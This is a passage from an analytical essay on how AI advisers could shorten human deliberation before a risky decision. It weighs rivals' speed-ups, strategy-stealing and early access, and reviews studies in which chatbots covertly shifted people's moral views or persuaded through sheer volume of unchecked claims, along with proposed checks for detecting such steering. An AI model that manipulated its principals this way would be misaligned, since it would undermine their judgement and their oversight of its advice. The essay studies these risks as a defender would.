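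Suppose an AI simulates the directors' ten weeks ten times, varying who speaks first and which report they read on the first day. If all ten simulated boards hold the system back, it hardly matters which procedure was correct. If six release it and four hold it back, the simulations don't show what the directors really think. On Carlsmith's view, there may be no settled fact to find, and the directors have to decide for themselves.

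### Why Christiano wants moral change to be slow

Christiano expects technology to transform the world within decades, but he wants people's values to change slowly. He argues that the kinds of moral change people know and trust involve many people thinking and talking together, refining their norms, making small changes to themselves and raising new generations. He would let people change faster than in the past, but never so fast that they risk losing their footing. He does not think that being able to make a person much smarter is a reason to do it immediately.

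On this view, people could remove the parts of themselves that frighten them one at a time, using moral philosophy, political philosophy and psychology to decide on each step. Christiano accepts that AI may eventually work out what people want without consulting actual people. He wouldn't do this until everyone was ready for it, "many years after it first becomes possible".

Much of this case is persuasive. After a small change, people who disagree can still understand one another and reverse it. A new generation also includes people with no reputation to protect or old argument to win. A group of AI copies arguing overnight would have neither advantage unless someone worked out how to imitate it.

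But more time can also make reflection worse. Christiano worries that a community sheltered from competition could keep its bad habits of thought and reach insane conclusions, or that careless people would eventually drive themselves mad. His slow process is also meant for humanity's long-run values, so it gives a principal a strong reason not to take only two weeks to decide how to use distant galaxies, but a much weaker reason to spend ten weeks on a product release.

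### The case for faster reflection

Slow reflection helps because it gives people time to hear objections, get past moods, and see how a principle works in practice. The passage of time is not itself a reason to believe anything. A director who has held a view for thirty years has had more chances to hear objections to it, but she may have ignored them all. An AI can supply many of the objections in a day, so the board needs extra time only for the benefits that AI can't supply.

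People also rely on others' thinking without losing their independence. Patients take a surgeon's advice, and boards act on the opinions of lawyers and engineers. Moral advice is a harder case, because many people find it odd to believe that something is wrong just because an expert says so. Yet they often ask a wise friend what she would do and come away with reasons they can use themselves. An AI that explains its reasons can help in the same way.

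Deliberating without AI advisers may also be worse than it sounds. A board with a one-month lead and no advisers would have to rush rather than deliberate calmly for ten weeks, and its tired directors would go along with the most confident speaker. Their conclusion would depend heavily on fatigue and on whichever report they happened to read first, so avoiding AI advice would not make it more authentic.

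Sobel's later work supports this point, although he was among the main critics of ideal advisers in 1994. In 2009 he defended the use of idealised desires in theories of well-being, on the grounds that they rest on a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. He observes that a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream includes cleansing her palate between flavours and making sure that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first spoonful. The test helps her discover her own preference without imposing one. An adviser can help a director in a similar way by correcting a false belief about how attackers use the system. The comparison is limited because Sobel is discussing what is good for the person who chooses, and a release also affects people who didn't choose it.

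In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an artificial moral adviser that would take its user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. It could be quick, and more consistent than its user. The user chooses the principles and can understand how they lead to the advice. But the adviser may leave those principles unexamined, and they are what a director needs to think about during a pause.

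Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020, partly because they thought advice of this kind would leave the user too passive. It would ask what she means by a word, challenge her facts, point out contradictions and press her on what follows from her view. She would reach the conclusion herself and, ideally, get better at moral reasoning. The chatbot that Li and colleagues tested before group discussions worked roughly like this, and the discussions improved.

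The Socratic assistant does best on the standard of understanding, but it is also the slowest of these tools because the director has to answer its questions. In the earlier estimate, AI could speed up only a fifth of the week that directors spend changing their minds. A Socratic adviser might leave that fraction unchanged but make their deliberation that week much better. Its questions aren't neutral, since someone chooses which assumptions to challenge, but a board can look for that kind of steering.

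### Which doubts concern speed

Deliberating too fast is a different problem from letting someone else do the thinking. Suppose a board gives the release question to an AI, ignores it for ten weeks, and then signs the AI's recommendation. The conclusion is no more the board's own than if the directors had signed the next morning.

The directors on the second board are uploads, or computer emulations of particular people's brains, which Rice lists as one way to deliberate. Suppose they think fifty times faster than the originals. They read the reports, argue and change their minds over what feels to them like ten weeks, but finish in about a day and a half. If the emulations count as the same people as the originals, which some philosophers would deny, the thinking is entirely the directors' own.

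The golfers' problem is outsourcing. They don't understand the reasons, they are relying on a score or on trust, and a different AI procedure might have given them a different answer. Sobel's and Rosati's objections belong here too, because slowing down a strange adviser would not make it less strange. More time would help only if the directors used it to work through the argument.

The emulated board avoids all of this, but its speed creates other problems. The people whose networks are at risk can hardly reply within a day and a half. No real-world trial finishes in that time, and nobody outside the board has tried living with its new principle. Christiano shares these concerns, which matter most when a decision is hard to reverse. A principal that can undo a choice can act now and find out later whether it still endorses it, but it has to find out before signing a treaty that machines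 will enforce forever.

The earlier division of labour, with an f of 0.6, does fairly well on both counts, because the directors delegate only the steps where a well-chosen procedure is enough. Delegating the rest would save them more than a week, but they would then have authorised a moral view without holding it.

The schedule doesn't give the directors enough time to live with their decision. They can spare only a day or two of their lead, so they can sleep on it but cannot wait a week. If they start the consultation early, they could have about five days with the decision before they sign it.

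## Checking that the advisers informed the principal and did not steer

The directors can also use those five days to find out how they formed their view. Fast advice can replace reflection in two ways. A director may defer, accepting a conclusion because the AI recommended it. Or she may follow the argument attentively but be persuaded by something other than good reasons, such as false claims, a one-sided selection of true ones, or the sheer amount of material. This can happen without anyone intending it. Either way, she may believe she thought the matter through, so asking her whether she did is a poor test.

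### Deferring to advice that seems good enough

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people follow moral advice because of its reasons. In their largest experiment, 663 people in the UK considered an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to an online buyer for $300. They answered on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) and talked to an AI about other problems. The AI then advised them to take the selfish option. Some participants read arguments for that option, others read only the recommendation, padded with a restatement of the dilemma, and the rest read absurd arguments, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

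Reading sensible arguments made no detectable difference compared with reading none. Across both groups, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9. Absurd arguments pushed people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

A poor record didn't protect people from the AI's influence either. In another of the experiments, with 490 participants, the AI first answered several questions either sensibly or uselessly. The useless version told one user with idle teammates to keep at least three varieties of potted plant in the workspace. People trusted this version much less, but its later moral advice influenced them just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. A director who says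 she is skeptical of the AI's advice may therefore still be following it.

These dilemmas were small, and the case for an extra $100 is so obvious that many participants had probably already thought of it. Directors deciding on a release have far more reason to examine the arguments. Still, the results suggest that an adviser can explain its reasons without the explanation affecting the decision.

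Deference can also leave people less prepared for later decisions. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues) describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles. In some games an AI revealed the best move at critical moments, in others it only warned that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help. Players who saw the best move did well at that point, but on later moves they made more mistakes and took longer. Warnings helped less at the critical moment, but players who received them also did better afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a full recommendation from a warning alone.

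Both kinds of help were better than none, and the decline appeared within a game, so the experiment doesn't show a permanent loss of skill. But as in the game, directors have to keep making decisions after a release. If attackers start to misuse the system, directors who adopted a recommendation may not know which of their assumptions has failed. An adviser that first points them to the two or three most important assumptions, and withholds its own verdict, would probably prepare them better.

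### Persuasion by quantity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

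The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

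Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. If directors were as easily persuaded, a board of nine that began six to three against release could end six to three in favour. Directors would know more about their subject than most participants did, but the AI still had a 5.4-point advantage over human persuaders among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

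*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, looked at what makes AI persuasive. It had 19 models talk to 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. Giving the model personal information about its audience increased persuasion by less than one point, so a board wouldn't gain much protection by keeping its directors' files from the adviser.

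All of these models had instructions to persuade, which a board would not give its adviser. The results therefore show how far a biased adviser could sway people, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary advisers are biased.

Moral judgements can shift in the same way. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues' (2026) *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if their rating was high and for strictness if it was low, without telling them it was doing so. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts they discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

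Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out another explanation that could account for this pattern, which is that extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer a second time. But the sample is small. The most useful finding for a board is that participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't notice its influence.

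Political persuasion mostly fades, but it takes months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A board that votes within days of last talking to an adviser would do so while most of the effect remained.

### Why haste makes both problems worse

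Directors save the most time when they adopt advice without examining it. Poulidis and colleagues note that warnings help only people with the time and attention to act on them, and that a reliable recommendation may work better when speed matters most. A hurried board therefore has a reason to ask for recommendations, even though they do the least to keep directors thinking.

Haste also makes the board depend more on the AI's ability to produce a lot of material quickly. When the researchers took this ability away, the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments. At three minutes per claim, a director would need nearly two hours to check the 37 claims from one conversation. A second AI could do much of this checking, as an automated fact-checker did in the experiments,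 but it would have more trouble telling whether a set of true claims gives a fair picture.

Checking is also the easiest step to drop, because the decision looks the same whether or not the directors did it. If they skip their research, by contrast, they will notice the gaps when they try to decide.

### When a slow answer looks like a careful one

Directors might feel safer with an adviser that appears to take its time. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how people interpret a delay. They asked 240 Americans to use GPT-4o for creative or advisory tasks and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. The delay was artificial, and the model was the same throughout. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.8 after the shortest wait and 6.1 after either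 of the longer ones. About 31% of those who noticed a delay thought it meant the AI was thinking. Trust in the answers didn't change, which limits the harm from this effect.

People make a similar inference about one another. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports on thirteen studies in *Communications Psychology*. Participants considered slow, deliberate reasoners more intelligent and reliable than quick, intuitive ones, even when both got the right answer. Language models such as ChatGPT showed the same preference, so a second AI that grades an adviser's work may also give credit for a show of effort. If the advisers debate overnight, the directors should judge the debate by its arguments and ignore how long it took.

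A delay can still help the person who waits. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-designed pauses made people better at distinguishing good advice from bad and less reliant on AI. In their own experiment, though, only five people described using the wait productively, for instance to plan their next question. The directors will need something specific to do during their five days.

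### Five checks

Before consulting the adviser, each director writes down how she would vote, how likely she thinks serious harm is, her main reasons, and what would change her mind. This check has the best support of the five, because researchers used the same before-and-after comparison to detect persuasion that people had not noticed. If seven of nine directors have moved towards release and none can name a fact that changed her mind, the board should re-examine what the adviser told them.

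The record should include each director's vote as well as their opinion of the risk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, but that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. An adviser might therefore change how a director votes without changing their opinion of the risk.

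A record cannot show whether a change was for the better, since good information changes minds too. It also misses earlier influence, such as months of using the same AI at work or a rival's persuasion campaign. Directors may become reluctant to abandon a view they have written down, so it is better to keep the records sealed until the end.

**One check is to assign advisers to opposite sides**, with one arguing for release and the other against it. None of the persuasion experiments above put two opposed AIs in front of the same person, so the evidence for this check is indirect. If people respond to the number of claims, the wordier adviser may win, so the board should hold both sides to the same length and number of claims. Directors should also read the two cases as documents before they talk to either adviser, because in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive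 than a 200-word message from the same model.

This arrangement would not reveal when both advisers leave out a fact or an option, or when a model argues weakly for a position because its developer trained it to avoid that position.

**The board can vary the order of the arguments.** Half the directors read the case for release first, and the other half read the case against it first. The evidence for this check is thin. Landes and colleagues shuffled their dilemmas and Tan and colleagues shuffled their tasks, as is standard in experiments, but neither team reported how much the order mattered. If the directors who read the case for release first are much keener on release than the others, the two groups should swap documents and discuss why. On a board of nine, a gap of one or two votes could easily be chance. Varying the order also doesn't correct a slant that runs through both documents.

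One check is for the directors to restate their reasons without the AI. Once they have a provisional view, they put the advisers and their notes away. Each director then takes a few minutes to explain her choice, give the best argument against it, and apply her reasons to a case the advisers never discussed. A director who deferred to a recommendation without reasons may have little to say. The chess experiment also suggests looking at what people do once the help stops, although it didn't test restatement as a safeguard.

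A director could pass by fluently repeating something false. Staff can catch this by fact-checking what the directors say, which is much less work than checking everything the AI wrote. If each of nine directors relies on four claims, staff have at most 36 to check, about as many as the AI made in a single conversation. Fact-checking would still miss a director who deferred to the AI first and then found respectable reasons for her choice.

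To check for steering, the directors can wait three days and then hold a second vote without consulting the advisers again. The delay lets tiredness and the mood of the meeting pass, but it would reveal little of the persuasion that the experiments measured. If the effect shrank by the same percentage each day and about 39% of it remained after a month, only about 9% would be gone after three days. It may fade faster at first, but the moral shifts that Teng and colleagues found had not faded at all after two weeks.

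The effects of helpful reflection can last as long as those of hidden persuasion, so a view that lasts may be a good or a bad sign. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI increased intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The gain showed no detectable decay after 14 days. If the board can withdraw its product, it should also schedule a vote six months after release, when the effect of any persuasion should have faded much further.

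### What the checks add to the pause

The times below are guesses for a board of nine whose staff prepare the materials in advance.

| Check | Work for each director | Time added to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Record views beforehand | 1 hour | None, if done before the pause starts |
| Read opposed cases | 4 hours | Half a day |
| Vary the order | None | None |
| Restate the reasons without AI | 4 hours, mostly listening to colleagues | Half a day |
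| Ask again after a delay | Half an hour | 3 days |
| **Total** | **9.5 hours** | **4 days** |

The checks add a time V to the pause calculated earlier, which was about 4.1 weeks with f = 0.6 and AI that is fifty times faster. This extends the pause to about 4.7 weeks, the same as if f had fallen to 0.54, and makes it two or three days longer than the board's one-month lead. Starting the consultation early shortens the pause to about 4.2 weeks, roughly a day less than the lead.

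Faster AI would not shorten V, so the checks take up a larger share of the pause as everything else speeds up. They would add about 6% to a ten-week deliberation, but 16% to one that early consultation and AI have cut to 3.6 weeks. This makes the checks more tempting to skip when the directors are relying on AI the most.

If the lead turns out to be shorter, the board should first cut most of the three-day wait, which takes three-quarters of the checking time and would probably catch the least persuasion. Shortening it to one night reduces V to two days. The board should keep the written records and the varied order however little time it has, because they don't lengthen the pause.

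## Finding out whether rivals gain the same speed

The board's schedule works only if its competitor doesn't speed up while the directors deliberate. But the competitor can use AI too, and may prefer to use it for research and sales. The rivals' speed-up, c, is how many times faster they advance because of AI. If their capability used to double every d months, it now doubles every d/c months. During a pause of T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(cT/d) relative to that of a principal that has stopped.

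How much ground the principal loses depends on how its rivals use their AI. Rivals who use it only to compete run at the higher speed for the whole pause. Rivals who also use it to deliberate pause too, so the principal loses ground to them only for the extra time its own pause lasts. Rivals without comparable AI stay at a c of about 1, so the principal keeps the full benefit of its advisers.

A principal can seldom count on its rivals to deliberate. They may not face the same decision, and a rival with a simple, fixed goal has little to think about. Even if a rival does pause, when competition is speeding up, a principal that pauses early loses less than a rival that pauses for the same length of time a year later, although the rival will probably have better advisers by then.

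### Rivals who use AI only to compete

The government in the earlier example needs twelve months to decide without AI and 2.6 months with it, and its rivals double every four months. Suppose AI makes those rivals three times faster. They would then grow by a factor of about 3.8 during the 2.6-month pause, compared with 1.6 at their old pace. If the government deliberated for twelve months without AI, these faster rivals would grow by a factor of 512.

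| Rivals' speed-up | Rivals' gain in 12 months, unaided | Rivals' gain in 2.6 months, aided | What is left of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 8× | 1.6× | 4.0 months |
| c = 2 | 64× | 2.5× | 2.0 months |
| c = 3 | 512× | 3.8× | 1.3 months |
| c = 6 | 262,144× | 15× | 0.7 months |

The largest figure illustrates how quickly the disadvantage of pausing without AI advisers becomes too great to accept. It is not a forecast, since no rival could double every three weeks for a year.

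At a c of about 4.6, the government loses a factor of 8 during the aided pause, the same as it lost during the unaided pause before rivals sped up. The advisers make the pause 4.6 times shorter, but rivals get 4.6 times as much done in each month of it. At a c of 6, the government is still far better off with advisers than without them, but it loses nearly twice as much ground as it once lost by thinking for a whole year. Making the advisers infinitely fast would raise the break-even point only from 4.6 to 5. The board, with an f of 0.6, breaks even at a much lower c, about 2.4.

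Amdahl's law applies to rivals as well. If AI sped up 80% of their work fifty-fold, their c would also be 4.6. So rivals gain less ground during a pause than they used to only if AI speeds up deliberation more than it speeds up competition. That could easily be the case when rivals have to build factories, run trials and win customers. The developers whom Demirer and colleagues tracked wrote code much faster with AI but published only 30% more releases, which would correspond to a c of about 1.3. AI research may speed up more, at least where a computer can score the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology as a whole to advance about ten times faster. At a c of 10, rivals would grow about 90-fold in 2.6 months.

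A principal also has to avoid counting the same speed-up twice. AI companies already use AI in their research, so the four-month doubling that METR measured includes any speed-up they now get from it. A principal who uses that figure for d should include only further acceleration in c.

The lead test changes in the same way. A rival that was four months behind at its old pace needs only 1.3 months to catch up at a c of 3. The 2.6-month pause, which used to fit comfortably within the lead, is now twice as long as the lead, and the government would have to raise f from 0.8 to about 0.91 to pass. The board has even less room, because its 4.2-week schedule, with the checks and an early start to consultation, leaves only about a day of its one-month lead. If its competitor speeds up by a factor of 1.3, the lead shrinks to 3.3 weeks and the pause is six days too long.

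### Pauses that recur

A company that releases a new system every year may have to stop and think every year. Suppose two principals start with equal capability, which doubles every four months for each. Only one of them pauses, once a year, for a deliberation that takes three months unaided. After three years, it has lost nine months of growth, and its share of their combined capability has fallen from 50% to about 17%. With advisers, at the same f of 0.8 and s of 50, each pause lasts about twenty days, and the pausing principal's share after three years is about 42%. If AI made both principals' capability grow three times faster, that share would be about 1% unaided and 27% aided.

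The loss continues for as long as the pauses do. The aided principal has about 25% after ten years and 3% after thirty. Each pause multiplies its position relative to its rival by the same fraction below one, so that position eventually shrinks to almost nothing. Shorter pauses only slow this down. The principal's relative position halves every sixteen months without advisers and about every six years with them.

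*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same point with two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles their money every year and the other triples it. Both get rich, but after ten years the slower investor has less than 2% of the total. The gap matters if power is relative, as in a war or an auction, but it matters much less to someone who wants a fixed amount of something, such as enough land to live on, because the slower investor can still afford that.

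The calculation assumes that growth never ends and that pausing does nothing to speed it up. If everyone eventually reaches the same physical limits, shares stop changing and the principal keeps whatever share it has by then. A pause may also speed up later growth enough to make up for the lost time. The aided principal loses about twenty days a year, so it keeps up if deliberation makes it about 6% faster for the rest of the year, for example by helping it avoid a failed product. The unaided principal would need to be 33% faster. An occasional good decision could plausibly provide a 6% gain, so a short annual pause to deliberate about strategy might not slow growth overall. Reflection on values is less likely to make up for the lost time, because its purpose is to decide what the capability is for.

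### Whether careful principals can copy their rivals

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that people can match whatever an unaligned AI of similar size does to gain influence. If that holds, people should not keep losing their share of power to AI. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains why with an example in which humanity mistakenly gives 10% of its power to an AI system. Humanity can then divide itself into nine groups with 10% each and have every group copy the AI. By symmetry, each group should do about as well as the AI, so people keep about 90%.

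The symmetry fails if people cannot work out what the AI is doing or lack the means to do it themselves. The mathematics behind the argument also applies narrowly. Christiano relies on results by Jessica Taylor about games in which the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total. One of her theorems covers only a very specific type of game. Another requires a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance, but a board guessing at its competitor's unreleased work does not know its competitor's strategy.

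A principal that pauses has chosen not to copy its rivals' whole strategy, which includes never pausing. It can still copy much of that strategy by letting its AI gather flexible influence while people think about how to use that influence. But if the board is deciding whether to release a dangerous system, copying its rivals would mean releasing it.

Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail, and recklessness bears most directly on pausing. An actor willing to risk catastrophe can take steps that a careful one would stop to examine. Suppose that skipping the 2.6-month pause spares a rival a 1.6-fold loss but exposes it to some chance of ruin. On average, the rival gains by skipping the pause if that chance is below about 36%. Advisers reduce the temptation, because without them the pause would take twelve months and this threshold would be 88%. Faster competition increases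 the temptation, and at a c of 3 the threshold is 74% even with advisers. These figures assume that the ruin falls on the gambler alone. If the disaster would hit everyone equally, it would not reduce the reckless actor's share, and nothing in the competition would discourage the gamble.

Persuasion gives a rival AI a different kind of advantage, because an AI with fixed goals may be much harder to influence than people, who can be talked out of theirs. The board added four days of checks to protect itself from its own advisers, and it would need further checks against a campaign by a competitor's AI. At a c of 3, the competitor makes as much progress in those four days as it used to make in twelve.

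Actors with simple goals may also find it easier to work together. Two AI systems that each want as much computing power as possible can state that goal in a line and check whether a deal meets it. Nine directors who disagree about what their company owes to strangers take a week to settle their differences before they can offer anyone else a deal. A coalition of simple actors could share research or divide up markets while the board is still talking.

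Christiano defends the assumption as an approximation. He accepts that it can fail in many ways, but he treats the failures as problems to study separately and argues that some of them cause only limited losses. For example, people who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does may spend more now and end up with less long-run influence. Christiano thinks this could give the AI a one-time advantage, after which people who copy its strategies keep the share they have left. Dai found this too glib, because people could lose much of the future's potential value even if the AI gained an advantage only once. Some other readers concluded from Christiano's list of failures that the assumption is too far from the truth to be useful.

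Whether a loss happens once or keeps recurring seems to me the right thing to ask about a pause.

A principal that starts level with its rivals and makes a single 2.6-month pause at the old pace ends up with a 39% share, which it can keep if it matches them from then on. Christiano's defence works well for that principal, but it does not help one that has to stop before every dangerous step while reckless rivals carry on.

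### How long rivals lack comparable AI

Rivals can often buy the same AI on the day it comes out. If its developer withholds it, they may have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

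The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

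The lag varies by skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack computer networks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure, from October 2026, for the successor model, GLM-5.3.

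The most recent figures for how far open-weight models lag in general ability vary widely between models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates using a common index of test scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Nobody has measured the lag on the skills a board most needs from an adviser, such as explaining a moral disagreement fairly.

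Followers may also be advancing faster than leaders. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models. Using METR's measure of task length, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. If both trends held, the followers would catch up in a little under a year. But Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly, which is a reason to doubt that the trends will hold. Catching up is also usually easier than taking the lead.

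A principal can use the same kind of comparison to estimate a particular rival's relative speed. If the rival was six months behind a year ago and is four months behind now, it has covered fourteen months of the principal's progress in twelve, so its relative speed is about 1.2. The estimate will be too low if the rival keeps its best work private.

A rival may also be able to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight leader, lists at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points lower than the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. A large company can rent the hardware it needs, so these limits mostly hold back small rivals.

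If rivals have to wait four months for comparable AI, the government can finish its 2.6-month pause before they get it, and they gain only a factor of 1.6. But the government has to start promptly. Suppose it spends the first three months testing its adviser, and its rivals become three times faster once they have comparable AI. They then run at their old pace for one month of the pause and at triple speed for the other 1.6, and gain a factor of 2.7. The government therefore needs to do as much of the testing as it can on earlier models.

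### Giving careful actors a head start

A developer could lengthen this period by letting careful actors use a new model first. In computer security, AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A government or a board could similarly use a head start to finish deliberating before its rivals speed up.

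Preparation time helps only if people act before it runs out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The time between writing a fix and delivering it used to be fairly safe, but faster attackers have made it dangerous. A slow institutional step in a deliberation could become riskier for the same reason.

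In June 2026 the US government influenced who could use two companies' best models. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* puts at 20. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports that the partners were based in the United States, although their staff abroad could also use the model. Two weeks earlier the government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably enforce the order. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic then got permission to restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

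These restrictions show that giving a chosen few early access is practical, at least for a short time. OpenAI expected to release GPT-5.6 more widely within weeks. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. A month is long enough for the government to do some useful thinking, but not to finish deliberating. If it needed the full 2.6 months and its rivals tripled their speed after the first month, the rivals would gain a factor of 2.7, instead of the 3.8 they would gain by tripling it from the start.

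Choosing the recipients is much harder. The government chose them for security reasons, and a network operator good at fixing software flaws may be no more thoughtful than its competitors. If developers rewarded caution with early access, every company would claim to be cautious. A developer could ask for evidence, such as a record of delayed releases or a written plan for the deliberation, but a company can write a plan without meaning to follow it.

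The recipient could also use the adviser to get ahead instead of pausing, because a model that can analyse test reports for a board can usually help its engineers too. Developers have some control while a closed model runs on their own systems, because they can monitor its use and withdraw access. They could offer a limited number of sessions for the directors and their staff, with no access for automated research. These measures would catch large-scale misuse but probably miss an engineer asking for a few good ideas.

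Developers have the earliest access. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, so the public lag can understate their head start. Nobody selected these companies for caution, and they are among the principals with the strongest reasons to hurry. Giving careful customers access a month before other customers does nothing about a developer that has already used the model for three months.

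Restricting access also creates political opposition. OpenAI objected that the government's process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders who need them. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Excluded companies might also put more effort into building their own models, which would shorten the next head start.

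Giving careful actors early access seems most useful for a single decision with a known date, such as a regulator's ruling on a new kind of system. The recipients are then few and easy to identify, and a month or two of early access may cover most of the pause. It is much less promising for protecting everyone who wants to think carefully, because the advantage is temporary and the need for pauses recurs.

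### The computing power that advisers use

Advisers run on the same kinds of chips as the AI that does a company's research. If the company has stopped completely, its chips are idle and advisers can use them without slowing anything down. If it has stopped only in part, advisers and research compete for chips. A company that gives 5% of its research computing to its advisers for 2.6 months loses about four days of progress, which is small compared with the pause.

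A single board's deliberation would probably also cost little. AISI estimates that a simulated attack in which Claude Opus 4.6 processed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost about $85. At that rate, a hundred equally long debates about the release would cost about $8,500. Prediction could use far more tokens, because an AI might simulate thousands of versions of the board to see how often they agree.

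Supply could still become a problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Principals with little computing power of their own might then have to wait or use a weaker model. If a shortage cut the government's advisers from fifty times human speed to five, its pause would grow from 2.6 months to 4.3. Rivals at a c of 3 would then gain a factor of more than 9 during the pause, instead of 3.8. The shortage might slow rivals too, but a rival that owns its chips would be less affected. A principal that expects to need advisers in a hurry should therefore reserve computing power before the pause begins.

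## Gaining time for human deliberation when AI is not fast enough

However much computing power a government reserves, its people still have to do part of the deliberation at their own speed. With assisted reflection (f = 0.55), a twelve-month deliberation includes 5.4 months of human work. A government with a three-month lead therefore fails the lead test even if its advisers are infinitely fast. It can hand over more of its reflection to AI or look for a way to keep rivals from gaining 5.4 months on it while its people deliberate.

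### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

In 2021 Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. In his account, deliberation includes learning about the world, talking to others and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, building infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that AI will make competition so fast and complicated that people end up with whatever views and habits help them win.

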